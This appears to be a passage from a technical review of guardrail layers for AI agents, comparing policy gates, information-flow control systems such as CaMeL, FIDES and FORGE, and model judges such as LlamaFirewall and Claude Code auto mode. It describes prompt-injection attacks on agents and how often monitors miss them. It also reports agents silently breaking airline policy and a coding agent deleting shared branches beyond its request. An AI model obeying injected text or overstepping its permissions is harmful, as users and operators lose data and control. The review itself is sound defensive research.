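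Zhang and colleagues developed the rules on half of the attack cases and tested them on the other half. They used AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with 560 cases in which the agent often has to follow legitimate directions from outside sources. With the rules in place, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo across four models, and at most 0.7% succeeded on AgentDyn. Without a guardrail layer, attack success rates were only 3.1% to 6.9% on AgentDojo and 3.6% to 11.1% on AgentDyn. These baselines are far below the 39.9% that Shi and colleagues measured with GPT-4o, so the reductions in the two papers aren't directly comparable.

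The results for one of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, show what this protection cost:

| Layer | AgentDojo: tasks completed without attack | AgentDojo: attacks successful | AgentDyn: tasks completed without attack | AgentDyn: attacks successful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| ActGov | 75.5% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| ActGov, with rules from the other benchmark | 22.4% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |

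On AgentDojo, Progent completed more tasks than ActGov with this model but let through slightly more attacks. On AgentDyn, Progent's task completion fell sharply. The comparison is biased towards ActGov, because only ActGov's rules were developed using the first half of each benchmark. The cases were also split by pairs of user task and attack, so the same user task could appear in both halves.

When Zhang and colleagues moved the rules from one benchmark to the other, ActGov still stopped every attack but completed only 10% to 22% of the tasks. They present the low completion rate as a tradeoff for security in unfamiliar settings. An operator would more likely see an assistant that has mostly stopped working, and would have to develop new rules for each new set of tools.

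### Rule-breaking without an attacker

Agents also break rules when nobody is attacking them. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied this in the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. A simulated customer asks the agent to change or cancel a booking. The agent has a written policy of what the airline permits, but the tools carry out any well-formed call. If the agent cancels a booking against the policy, the tool still reports success. The benchmark then compares the final database with the correct one.

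In 78% of the observed failures with GPT-4o mini, the database was wrong although no tool had returned an error. An operator reading such a conversation would see a satisfied customer and a completed task. Rerunning the agent would not help much, since nothing shows which runs went wrong.

The four added gates are short functions that read the proposed call and the current database, then allow or reject the call. They block cancellations that break the fare rules, baggage changes that break the allowance, any change to the number of passengers, and changes to records that the agent has not yet read. The agent receives the reason for each rejection.

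Over 250 runs, five for each of 50 tasks, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). A repeat of the experiment with new random seeds and 15 runs per task produced a gain of 12.3 points. The agent also became more consistent, as its estimated chance of succeeding in all five runs of a task rose from 8% to 26%.

Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24, success rose by 5 points, which could be chance. Ray's stricter judge reduced the number of completed tasks, but here blocking increased it, because the forbidden change itself made the task fail.

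Reddy and colleagues also checked every block against the benchmark's reference solutions. They counted a block as correct if the reference solution avoided the same call:

| Gate | Blocks | Correct blocks | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cancellation rules | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| Passenger number | 9 | 9 | 100% |

They attribute nearly all of the gain to the cancellation gate. In a test with these four gates and a fifth candidate, removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate by 2 points, while removing any other gate raised it. That drop is much smaller than the overall gain of 12.4 points, so the test does not show how much of the gain came from this gate. The baggage gate was mostly wrong, since 40 of its 42 blocks stopped a change that the reference solution makes.

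In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. The agent passed this task in all 16 runs with the gates and in at most 1 of 16 without them. The gate checks the booking, not the customer's claims. In another task, the same gate kept blocking the agent, which never found a permitted alternative and failed all five runs.

When the test was repeated with GPT-5.2, a newer and stronger model, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. The size of the benefit is very uncertain because the result comes from five runs per task with no replication, and its confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. The stronger model still attempted forbidden changes, and gates blocked at least one call in 43 of the 250 runs. On three tasks where gates fired, the agent did worse than before.

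The gates also failed open so that programming errors would not block legitimate changes, though the harness recorded each error. The guarantee that a gate blocks a known violation therefore holds only while the gate's code works.

### Where the gates made no difference

If gates help by catching silent violations, they should do little where tools already reject forbidden calls. Reddy and colleagues tested this with two negative controls. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, the tools check many of the conditions and return an error when a call breaks them. After retail gates were added, successful runs fell from 40 of 64 to 37 of 64, a difference that could be due to chance. Part of the decline came from a faulty gate that rejected corrected calls that the tool would have accepted.

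The other control was the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark on which bad calls generally return errors. A gate that checked calls against the tool definitions blocked no calls in 200 entries, and the success rate was 52.5% without the gate and 51.0% with it. Both controls support the paper's explanation. They also suggest that an operator who can change the tools should build the rule into the tool where possible.

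The gain depends heavily on the choice of tasks. On eight airline tasks selected for frequent violations, it was 30 points instead of 12.4. A search for a second benchmark with permissive tools, clear rules and tasks that tempt an agent to break them found none.

The experiment also leaves two simpler explanations open. It did not test whether a more forceful prompt would have produced the same gain, although a prompt would not help much when a customer lies about the facts. The reason a gate gives for a rejection is also a hint, so some of the improvement may come from better information. The runs with new random seeds used the same 50 tasks for which the gates were built.

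### Approving the exact bytes that will run

A booking change is fully described by its arguments. A command to run a program file is not, because someone can change the file after it has passed the check. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a design for agents that run commands on a Windows computer. It borrows a principle from accounting, that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive operation, and divides the work among four roles:

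- The planner drafts the action.
- The policy gate allows it, denies it or asks a human.
- The executor runs it after checking the approval again.
- The auditor reviews the log on a schedule.

The gate ties each approval to the exact bytes of the file. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte changes, and the executor computes the hash again just before running the file. If the two hashes differ, the executor does not run the file. Each approval works only once, so an agent cannot reuse an earlier approval to delete a file.

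Jing added both protections after tests showed they were needed. In an earlier version, two of seven attempts to alter an approved file deleted a decoy, and after the fix none did. In the benchmark, the executor's check of the file raised the share of blocked attacks on approvals from 61.3% to 90.3%. Single-use approvals stopped all attempts to reuse an approval, up from 77.8% in an earlier version.

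The benchmark has 313 cases. They comprise 54 ordinary operations, 74 openly dangerous ones, 122 attempts to get a forbidden operation past the rules by disguising it, 31 attacks on the approvals, and 32 faults such as a missing policy file. The main measure is the success rate of the 117 disguised operations that could actually run:

| Configuration | Attack success |
|---|---:|
| No checks | 98.3% |
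| Rules applied to the text of commands | 43.6% |
| Full gate, executor and auditor | 30.8% |
| The same with a sandbox | 7.7% |

A sandbox is an operating-system restriction on what a process can read, write or connect to. The sandbox accounts for the entire drop from 30.8% to 7.7%. It limits a command's effect however the agent phrases the command, whereas written rules have to catch every phrasing of a forbidden command.

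These figures pessimistically count every request for human approval as an allowed operation, since the agent might approve its own request. The real system treats an unanswered request as a refusal, so an attentive reviewer could do better than 7.7%. Counted the same way, the version with the sandbox still had a false-allow rate of 23.0%, which matches 17 of the 74 openly dangerous operations.

The design wrongly denied 6 of the 54 ordinary operations, or 11.1%. The gate itself wrongly denied none. Jing traces the denials to folders where the gate permitted work but the sandbox did not allow writing.

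### The comparison with prompts

Jing also tested a prompt as the only safeguard. Jing instructed Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had them decide 150 of the cases five times each. They let through 78.1% of the dangerous operations and 94.7% of the disguised ones.

The scoring inflates these figures because it counted a request for confirmation as letting the operation through, even though the prompt had told the models to ask. One model never refused but asked for confirmation in about a third of its decisions. The 78.1% figure therefore shows the share of dangerous operations that could go through if nobody independent of the agent answers such requests, not the share that the models would have run without asking.

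Even with the randomness setting at zero, a model's five decisions on the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model.

### How far the 7.7% can be trusted

Jing designed the system, wrote the benchmark and ran the tests alone, on a single computer. Jing froze the benchmark before the evaluation, which prevented later adjustments in the system's favour, but still chose both the rules and the attacks.

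The 7.7% also comes partly from a simplified model of how the sandbox behaves. Jing later ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox. In the 66 cases that allowed a judgement, 5 attacks had an effect (7.6%). The agreement between the two rates is misleading, because none of the 5 attacks that the model predicted would succeed was among the 5 that did. One of the successful attacks deleted a file outside the permitted area.

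A direct comparison gives better evidence for the sandbox. Jing ran 88 of the attacks both with the real sandbox on and with it off. The sandbox stopped 45 attacks that ran without it, and no attack ran only with the sandbox on.

The benchmark also exposed four programming defects that design review had missed, including one that lost log entries when several processes wrote at once. Another made part of the gate reject everything, which made the gate look strict in the overall figures. A low attack success rate can therefore hide a broken component unless the tests also check that permitted actions succeed.

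### Whether the rules are the right ones

Each of these experiments measures the effect of a known rule on known tasks. The rule is produced outside the experiment, and its quality limits the results. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), Progent's guarantees depend heavily on whether its hand-written policies are correct and complete, and writing them remains error-prone.

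Language models can write the rules instead, but they make similar mistakes. Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 model to write AgentSpec rules from a few examples. The rules caught 87% of risky programs in new cases and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. For the household robot, 96% of the actions the rules flagged were dangerous, but the rules missed 29% of dangerous actions. When asked for a rule against unsafe pouring, the model banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. A rule about sensitive files covered only the files named in the examples, and a speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane.

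AgentSpec could run all of these rules exactly as written. A solver could find the gap in the speed limit only if somebody first stated that the limit should apply in every lane. Reddy and colleagues could identify the faulty baggage gate because the benchmark supplied a correct solution for each task. An airline using the same gate would have no such solutions and would need to review a sample of blocked changes by hand. If the airline's written policy were out of date, a gate could enforce it perfectly and still turn away customers the airline meant to help.

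## Experiments with layers that track where data came from

A layer that sees only the recipient, subject and body of an email call cannot tell whether the address came from the user or from an attacker's web page, or whether the body repeats a confidential file. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, note that an email may be safe when its body depends on a public document, but unsafe when it depends on both an untrusted document and a sensitive file. ActGov asks a language model where each argument came from. Other systems use ordinary code to record the data's origins as it moves.

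### Labels that travel with data

This technique is called information-flow control, and it dates from the 1970s. Software attaches a label to each piece of data and works out the label of anything derived from it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two kinds of label:

- An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted. Anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted.
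- A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file and Ben, Carla and Dan may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

The layer applies its rules to these labels. One rule allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced it. Another allows the agent to send data only to people who may read it. The second rule doesn't stop prompt injection by itself, but it limits the damage. An injected instruction could still trigger an email, but it could not send a confidential file to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

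Language models make labelling imprecise. An ordinary program's code shows which inputs went into each output, but a model's output may depend on anything in its context. The cautious assumption is that it depends on all of it. Under that assumption, a single untrusted email makes a simple agent's whole conversation untrusted, and the layer has to refuse every later payment in that task.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

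CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), avoids this by keeping untrusted data away from the model that plans the task. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants to send Bob a meeting reminder. Bob's address is in the user's latest email.

1. A privileged model receives the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder.
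2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it with its source and permitted readers. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter calls a quarantined model, which reads the email but has no tools. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable that inherits the email's label. The privileged model never sees it.
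4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter runs the policy for the email tool. This is a Python function that receives the arguments with their labels. If the address isn't one the user already trusts, the layer can ask the user to approve it.

An instruction injected into the email cannot add a step to the program, which is already written. But it might make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, so the design needs policies as well as two models. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* identified this weakness in an earlier two-model design by Willison, which lacked such policies.

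In an independent test on AgentDojo, *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that attacks aimed at the data succeeded in 49.1% of cases without a defence, 25.0% with CaMeL's two models but no policies, 23.1% with policies, and 0% in CaMeL's strict mode. Strict mode also tracks implicit flows, where data affects the outcome by determining which steps run. For example, if a program sends a reminder only when an email is marked urgent, the email's author can affect whether the reminder is sent even if it contains none of the email's text.

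Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give a second-hand figure of 67% for CaMeL's task completion on AgentDojo, but they don't give the undefended agent's rate for comparison. They attribute many of the failures to a policy that treats all untrusted inputs as equally risky. They also note that CaMeL's second model roughly doubles the number of model calls, so a task involving ten emails could take more than ten seconds longer.

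Because CaMeL's program exists before any tool runs, software can check the whole plan in advance. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates the program into a finite-state machine and tests every path through it. This can show, for example, that every path that opens a security ticket later closes it. Schneider's theorem rules out enforcing such a requirement by watching a single run, but here the checker examines all the planned paths before the run starts. If a path fails, the privileged model receives it as feedback and revises the program. The check only shows that the plan includes the closing step, and the ticket tool could still fail when called.

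### FIDES: hiding only what would change the label

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, which keeps the ordinary agent loop and doesn't require a program written in advance. When a tool returns data that would make the conversation's label more restrictive, FIDES stores that data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can still pass the variable to a tool, for example to forward three emails to a colleague without reading them.

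Some tasks require the planning model to learn something from the hidden data. Suppose the user asks the assistant to create a calendar event if any of three emails requests a meeting. FIDES can ask a quarantined model whether any of them does, restrict the answer to yes or no, and then reveal it to the planning model. An attacker who wrote one of the emails can influence only one bit of what the planner reads, so the operator may allow actions that depend on it. Another query extracts the meeting details, which go to the calendar tool without passing through the planner. The attacker could still cause a false calendar event, but could not redirect the agent to a different task.

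Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. After they corrected cases that the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks had succeeded against the ordinary agent and none against FIDES. With its policy checks switched off, FIDES let 21 through. The protection cost many completed tasks, even when there was no attack:

| Configuration | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
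| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four areas, compared with 84% for the undefended agent and 42% for the ordinary agent with policies. Part of the drop from 84% came from GPT-4o's poor handling of variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

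The security result depends on favourable labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. An operator does not know which fields future attacks will use, and would have to label more data as untrusted or risk missing a field that an attack uses.

### FORGE: rules over a graph of influences

FORGE, built by Palumbo and colleagues, works with existing agents. It records events, such as user messages, tool results and messages between agents, in a graph where an arrow connects each event to any later event that may depend on it. When an agent proposes an action, FORGE follows the arrows backwards to find everything that may have influenced it. A chronological log would be less precise when several agents work in parallel, because an earlier event may have had nothing to do with the action.

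Operators write the policy in Datalog, a logic language developed for querying databases. One of FORGE's rules, adapted to the assistant that pays the plumber, is: if untrusted content has influenced a transfer, block it unless the user named the recipient's account or the operator lists it as a known payee. In simplified notation:

```
Deny(a)     :- Transfer(a), Tainted(a), Recipient(a, r), not Approved(r).

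Approved(r) :- UserRequest(q), Mentions(q, r).
Approved(r) :- KnownPayee(r).

Tainted(e)  :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e)  :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
```

`:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The last line passes the taint from any event to every event that depends on it, directly or indirectly.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay the plumber's latest invoice, and an attacker has added a line to it with a different account number. The model reads the invoice and proposes a transfer to the new account. The transfer is tainted because the invoice is untrusted input. The new account number isn't in the user's request or the list of payees, so `Approved` is false and the layer blocks the transfer. If one agent had read the invoice and asked another to pay it, the layer would still block the transfer, because the graph includes the message between them.

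If the assistant proposes paying the plumber's known account, the transfer passes, even though the assistant has read untrusted text. But this rule does not check the amount, so if the attacker inflated the bill, the daily cap would have to limit the loss. The rule would also block an honest payment to a new plumber whose account number appears only on the invoice.

Palumbo and colleagues tested approval rules on a group of five agents that assess whether drugs cause particular health problems. Each agent that fetched official drug labels needed fresh approval for its current session. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised requests in 15 runs. With FORGE, no unauthorised requests went through. All 15 final answers were correct both with and without it. FORGE increased the average run time from 59 to 67 seconds because blocked agents had to obtain approval and try again.

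### Security and completed tasks

The same researchers compared several defences on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o, 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attack cases, each run five times. All the configurations below also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results. An attack counts as successful only if it had an effect, so attacks in which FORGE blocked every call the attacker wanted are not counted as successes.

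| Layer | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks successful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A model selects the permitted tools at the start | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FIDES rules, run in FORGE | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.3% |
| FORGE's own rules | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.2% |

Without the repeated request, attacks against the undefended agent succeeded in 25.2% of cases, and against FORGE's own rules in 0.8%.

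Agents completed nearly twice as many tasks under FORGE's rules as under the FIDES rules, with similar security. But the experiment applied the FIDES rules to AgentDojo's standard agent, without the variables that FIDES uses to keep untrusted text out of the conversation. The result therefore shows the advantage of checking individual arguments over checking the whole context, but not that FORGE outperforms the complete FIDES system.

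The simple tool selection completed 11 percentage points more tasks than FORGE's rules when there was no attack, though its 3.1% attack success rate may be too high for bank transfers. FORGE did not check the agent's final reply in this test, and the few attacks that succeeded under its rules changed only that reply, for example by making the agent recommend the attacker's hotel.

### When the plan depends on untrusted content

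Many useful tasks cannot be planned from the user's request alone. Costa and colleagues classify 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, 10% of travel tasks, 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks as ones where the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads. In some banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES generally blocks these tasks, as its policy intends.

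Researchers have proposed several ways to make some of these tasks possible again. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) allows a subordinate agent to read untrusted data and still use tools, as long as the labels permit each call. *SPA* (2026) allows plans with branches and loops that depend on untrusted data, but every step inside such a branch inherits the data's restrictions. FORGE's policy can handle some indirect requests, such as a request to delete the largest file, by calculating which file is largest and checking that the agent chose it.

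These methods don't make it safe to follow arbitrary instructions from an untrusted document. If a user asks the assistant to do whatever an email says, someone still has to decide whether to trust the sender.

### Labels that spread

Labels can become so restrictive that the agent can do almost nothing, a problem known as label creep. Suppose a conversation has permitted readers *R* and trust level *t*, and the agent reads data with permitted readers *A* and trust level *r*. The new label is (*R* ∩ *A*, min(*t*, *r*)), so the set of readers never grows and the trust level never rises. In the earlier example, only Ben and Carla may read the combined files. If the agent then opens a document that only Carla and Dan may read, it can send its results only to Carla. *APPA* (2026) proves that under such rules a label becomes more restrictive until no further input can change it.

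*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) simulated systems of different sizes and layouts and found that the number of agents and the distribution of tools among them strongly affected how far labels spread. Better system design reduced the loss of utility, but no design prevented it entirely, so the paper argues for declassification, which means deliberately relaxing a label.

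Software can also estimate which inputs actually influenced a call and drop the labels of the rest. *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the unnecessary labels with an agent based on Qwen3-8B, a small language model, but missed a real influence in 3.9% of episodes. With such estimates, an agent completes more tasks, but its operator can no longer be certain where data went. A human could approve each release instead, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests, but frequent requests bring back the risk that people approve them out of habit.

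### Writing and maintaining the policies

Users of CaMeL have to specify and maintain security policies, according to a passage Willison quotes from the CaMeL paper. Each tool needs a policy function, and Tallam and Miller warn that an organisation with hundreds of tools could end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules.

Palumbo and colleagues had a language model translate an airline's written policy into Datalog five times. On three tasks kept out of the translation, two of the five versions performed as well as a hand-written policy. The pipeline checked each translation against a model's reading of the original text. The translator and the checker used the same model, so the check could miss a misunderstanding they shared.

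### What the guarantees cover

The three systems offer different guarantees. CaMeL's design gives reasons to expect security, but Nikolaou and colleagues note that the original paper listed its lack of formality as a limitation.

Costa and colleagues show that tracking labels can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. It means that if the agent performs the same operations on two collections of data that differ only in their secrets, the public results are the same. This prevents the agent from copying a secret into a public place, but not from revealing it through its choice of actions. For example, if an assistant pays a clinic only when a confidential file confirms a treatment, anyone who can see the payment learns about the treatment. Preventing this too would mean forbidding almost every public action after the agent has read a secret. They assume that the labels are correct, that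 the model always gives the same output for the same input, and that the user's messages and the tool descriptions are trustworthy.

FORGE guarantees that an action never runs if the policy denies it, as long as every relevant action passes through the monitor and the graph accurately records the relevant events and influences. The layer can block a legitimate action if the graph has an unnecessary arrow, or miss an attack if an arrow is missing. The graph may be incomplete if code starts several tasks at once and the layer has to decide before it has recorded all their messages. Datalog rules can call a classifier, to judge whether a text is sensitive, for example, but the guarantee does not cover the classifier's mistakes.

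## Experiments with a second model as the judge

Code cannot test exactly whether an action stays within the user's request, just as it cannot test exactly whether an email contains personal data. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code repository). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. Code can detect a delete command, but it cannot determine whether the user meant only the copies on their own computer.

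Guardrail designers have used a second model as the judge. *InfrastructureSentinel* (Kumar, Tripathy and colleagues) names two early systems: Llama Guard (2023), which classified text against a fixed list of safety categories, and GuardAgent, in which a language model wrote code to monitor another agent's plans. Newer designs differ mainly in what the judge receives, when it runs, and what happens after it flags an action.

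### From a score to a verdict

The guardrail layer usually sends the judge the proposed action, the rules and part of the conversation. The threshold determines what happens when the judge's verdict is uncertain.

*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a gate that checks customer-service agents using yes-or-no questions. One question is whether the customer actually requested a cancellation, rather than only enquiring about it. The judge returns a probability for "yes", and the gate treats the answer as "no" only if that probability is 5% or less. At 3%, the gate sends the cancellation back to the agent with an explanation. At 30%, the cancellation goes through, although "no" is the more likely answer. This setting keeps false blocks rare but lets more mistaken actions through.

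In the auto mode of Claude Code, a coding agent, a classifier approves actions in place of the user. A fast check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower check, which reasons before it answers, reconsiders whatever the fast one flagged. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, a human takes over.

### Judges at several points in the loop

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) describes a set of checks that Meta uses in production. In one example, a travel-planning agent visits a review site containing a hidden instruction to send the user's chat history to an outside address. PromptGuard 2, a small classifier, scans the page and blocks it from reaching the agent if it detects the attack. If it misses the attack, AlignmentCheck, a larger language model, examines the agent's reasoning and stops the agent when its goal shifts away from planning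 the trip. Another component, CodeShield, uses fixed rules to scan code that the agent writes for known security flaws.

On a private test set in English, the larger version of PromptGuard 2 detected 97.5% of attacks at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless texts. It took 92 milliseconds to classify a text of 512 tokens (a few hundred words). The smaller version took 19 milliseconds and detected 88.7%. Both versions look for explicit tricks, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. Attacks that redirect the agent in ordinary language have less regular wording, so AlignmentCheck, which runs on a larger model, has to catch more of them.

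On AgentDojo, PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck together reduced the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%. The share of tasks completed fell from 47.7% to 42.7%, a loss of about one completed task in ten. Chennabasappa and colleagues still call AlignmentCheck experimental.

InfrastructureSentinel, built at Hewlett Packard Enterprise for agents that manage data centres, uses a model as a judge at four control points. The judge screens the user's request, the agent's planned tool calls, each call just before it runs, and the result afterwards. Its policies are in plain English, so a compliance officer can write them without programming.

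Kumar and colleagues compared this design with a single model that only screens requests. Detection rose from 60% to over 90% for direct prompt injection, from 25% to over 85% for injection through documents, and from 20% to over 50% for rules that depend on context. They report a false-block rate under 10%, but a rate close to 10% would mean about 1,000 false blocks in 10,000 ordinary actions. The paper doesn't give the number of test cases or a measured delay, so these results are weak evidence.

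The result for context-dependent rules also shows that a judge is the wrong tool for some of these rules. One such rule allows deletions over one gigabyte only at weekends. Code with access to a trusted clock and the size of the deletion could enforce it exactly, while the judge may have missed up to half of the violations.

### Checking a whole procedure

A judge that examines only the current action may not notice that the agent skipped an earlier step. ShieldAgent (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) addresses this by extracting checkable rules from policy documents and using logical reasoning to test the agent's sequence of actions against them. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) credits ShieldAgent with tracking the order of events, but objects that it reduces the meaning of a conversation to simple conditions or keyword matches. A verdict based on a condition such as "the customer has agreed"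 is easy to trace, but it can still be wrong if the customer agreed to something else.

PolicyGuide uses a model to follow the conversation as well as the agent's actions. If a customer's phone cannot send picture messages, for example, the telecom company's manual requires the agent to confirm that the phone has a signal, then that mobile data works, before checking the message settings. The customer makes most of the fixes on their own phone, so the agent may never make a tool call that a gate could block.

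Before deployment, a language model turns the policy into a graph of required steps. Each time the customer writes, a verifier starts from the last recorded position in the graph and checks which steps the conversation has completed. A fact counts only if a tool result confirms it, but the customer's consent can come from a message. The verifier stops at the first unfinished step and sends the agent an instruction to complete it. If the agent tries to change an account too early, the software removes the tool call and runs the verifier again.

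Kang and colleagues tested this on τ²-bench with GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier. They counted a task as solved only if the agent succeeded in all four runs:

| Tasks | No verifier | Verifier only before account changes | PolicyGuide |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

The large gain in telecom fits the design, because 54% of the requirements in that policy depend on the order of steps, versus less than 5% in the other two. The differences in retail could be due to chance. In a separate test on 20 airline tasks, simulated customers lied to obtain forbidden changes. They succeeded in 16 of 80 attempts (20.0%) without a verifier and 7 of 80 (8.7%) with PolicyGuide.

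These gains require much more time and money. An average retail conversation took 194 seconds instead of 35, and running times in the other areas grew by similar factors. The verifier cost 34 to 56 cents per task. PolicyGuide also lacks the always-on enforcement that Anderson required. After removing one unauthorised call, it lets a repeated call through until the customer writes again, and it fails open if the verifier breaks down.

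### Code for the records, a judge for the conversation

The gate in *Think Before You Act* divides each policy between code and a judge. Before the agent cancels a flight, code calculates how many hours have passed since the booking, and the judge answers questions about what the customer said. A written formula then combines the answers, because any one of several conditions may justify a cancellation.

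The judge, Kev-27B, is a decision model, which returns probabilities for fixed answers and writes no text. This makes it cheap, at an estimated 0.17 cents per airline task with GPT-4.1 as the agent. Each request took about 2.7 seconds of GPU time, but the paper leaves measuring the total delay for users to future work.

Tests on 50 airline tasks, again with GPT-4.1, separated the contributions of the parts:

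| Configuration | Tasks solved |
|---|---:|
| No gate | 50.0% |
| Every booking change sent back once, without a check | 50.0% |
| Judge alone | 57.1% |
| Code checks alone | 68.0% |
| Code checks and judge | 72.0% |

Code accounted for most of the improvement. The judge added four percentage points, or two tasks, and each configuration ran only once. With another agent, gpt-oss-120b, sending every change back for a second look helped as much as the full gate did. Some of the benefit attributed to judges may therefore come from giving the agent another try.

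One experiment tested the judge directly on 260 proposed booking changes with known correct verdicts. The judge caught 32 of the 101 wrong changes and flagged 2 of the 159 correct ones. Of the 101 wrong changes, 42 violated nothing that the judge's questions covered, because the questions were about the airline's policy and not about the customer's request, such as which day to book.

Results on completed tasks were mixed. In telecom, all eight agents improved, and the share of tasks they solved in all three runs rose by an average of 16.9 points, but this gain disappeared when a different model played the customer. On airline tasks, four of six agents improved on the same measure and two got worse. The gate also stops checking after two rejections and lets the next proposal through, even if the code would have found a violation in it. That may suit a benchmark scored on completed tasks,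 but a bank would need the gate to block that proposal by default.

### A classifier in place of the user

Claude Code originally asked the user for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic found that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. Most requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not show that users have stopped reading the requests.

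A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89%. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was making auto mode the default for individual and team plans.

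Before an action reaches the classifier, the software removes the agent's own messages and all tool results. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic measured each stage on three sets of actions:

| | False blocks, 10,000 ordinary actions | Misses, 52 real unauthorised actions | Misses, 1,000 invented data leaks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
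| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check sees only the actions that the fast one flagged, so it can release actions but never add a block. It removes most false blocks but also lets through some actions that should have been blocked, which is the trade-off Ray describes. Using two checks also saves time, since most actions need only a one-word answer from the fast one.

With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic advises users to keep personally reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems.

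Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, also tested auto mode by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more facts about the user's environment. In tests by another company, Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence of how well the classifier works, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded with the safeguards off. The tests showed a clearer effect in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, where turning on automatic review reduced the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

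### Shared blind spots

The main objection to model judges is that they may fail on the same actions as the agent. A judge matters only when the agent has proposed something wrong. If both models misread the same request or trust the same misleading document, the judge may miss the error. A good average score on invented test cases is weak evidence that it would catch such errors.

Anthropic's results fit this worry. Its classifier, a Claude model that judges Claude agents, missed 17% of real unauthorised actions but only 5.7% of invented data leaks. However, judging the real cases often meant deciding whether the user had given permission, which may be harder.

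One reply is to use a different model as the judge. *Think Before You Act* provides a rough test of this, because it swapped judges while keeping the code checks. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, success was 53.3% without a gate, 67.3% with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and 72.0% with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. With Haiku as the agent, success was 65.3% with Haiku as the judge and 66.0% with GPT-4.1. Success was slightly higher with a different model as the judge in both cases, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

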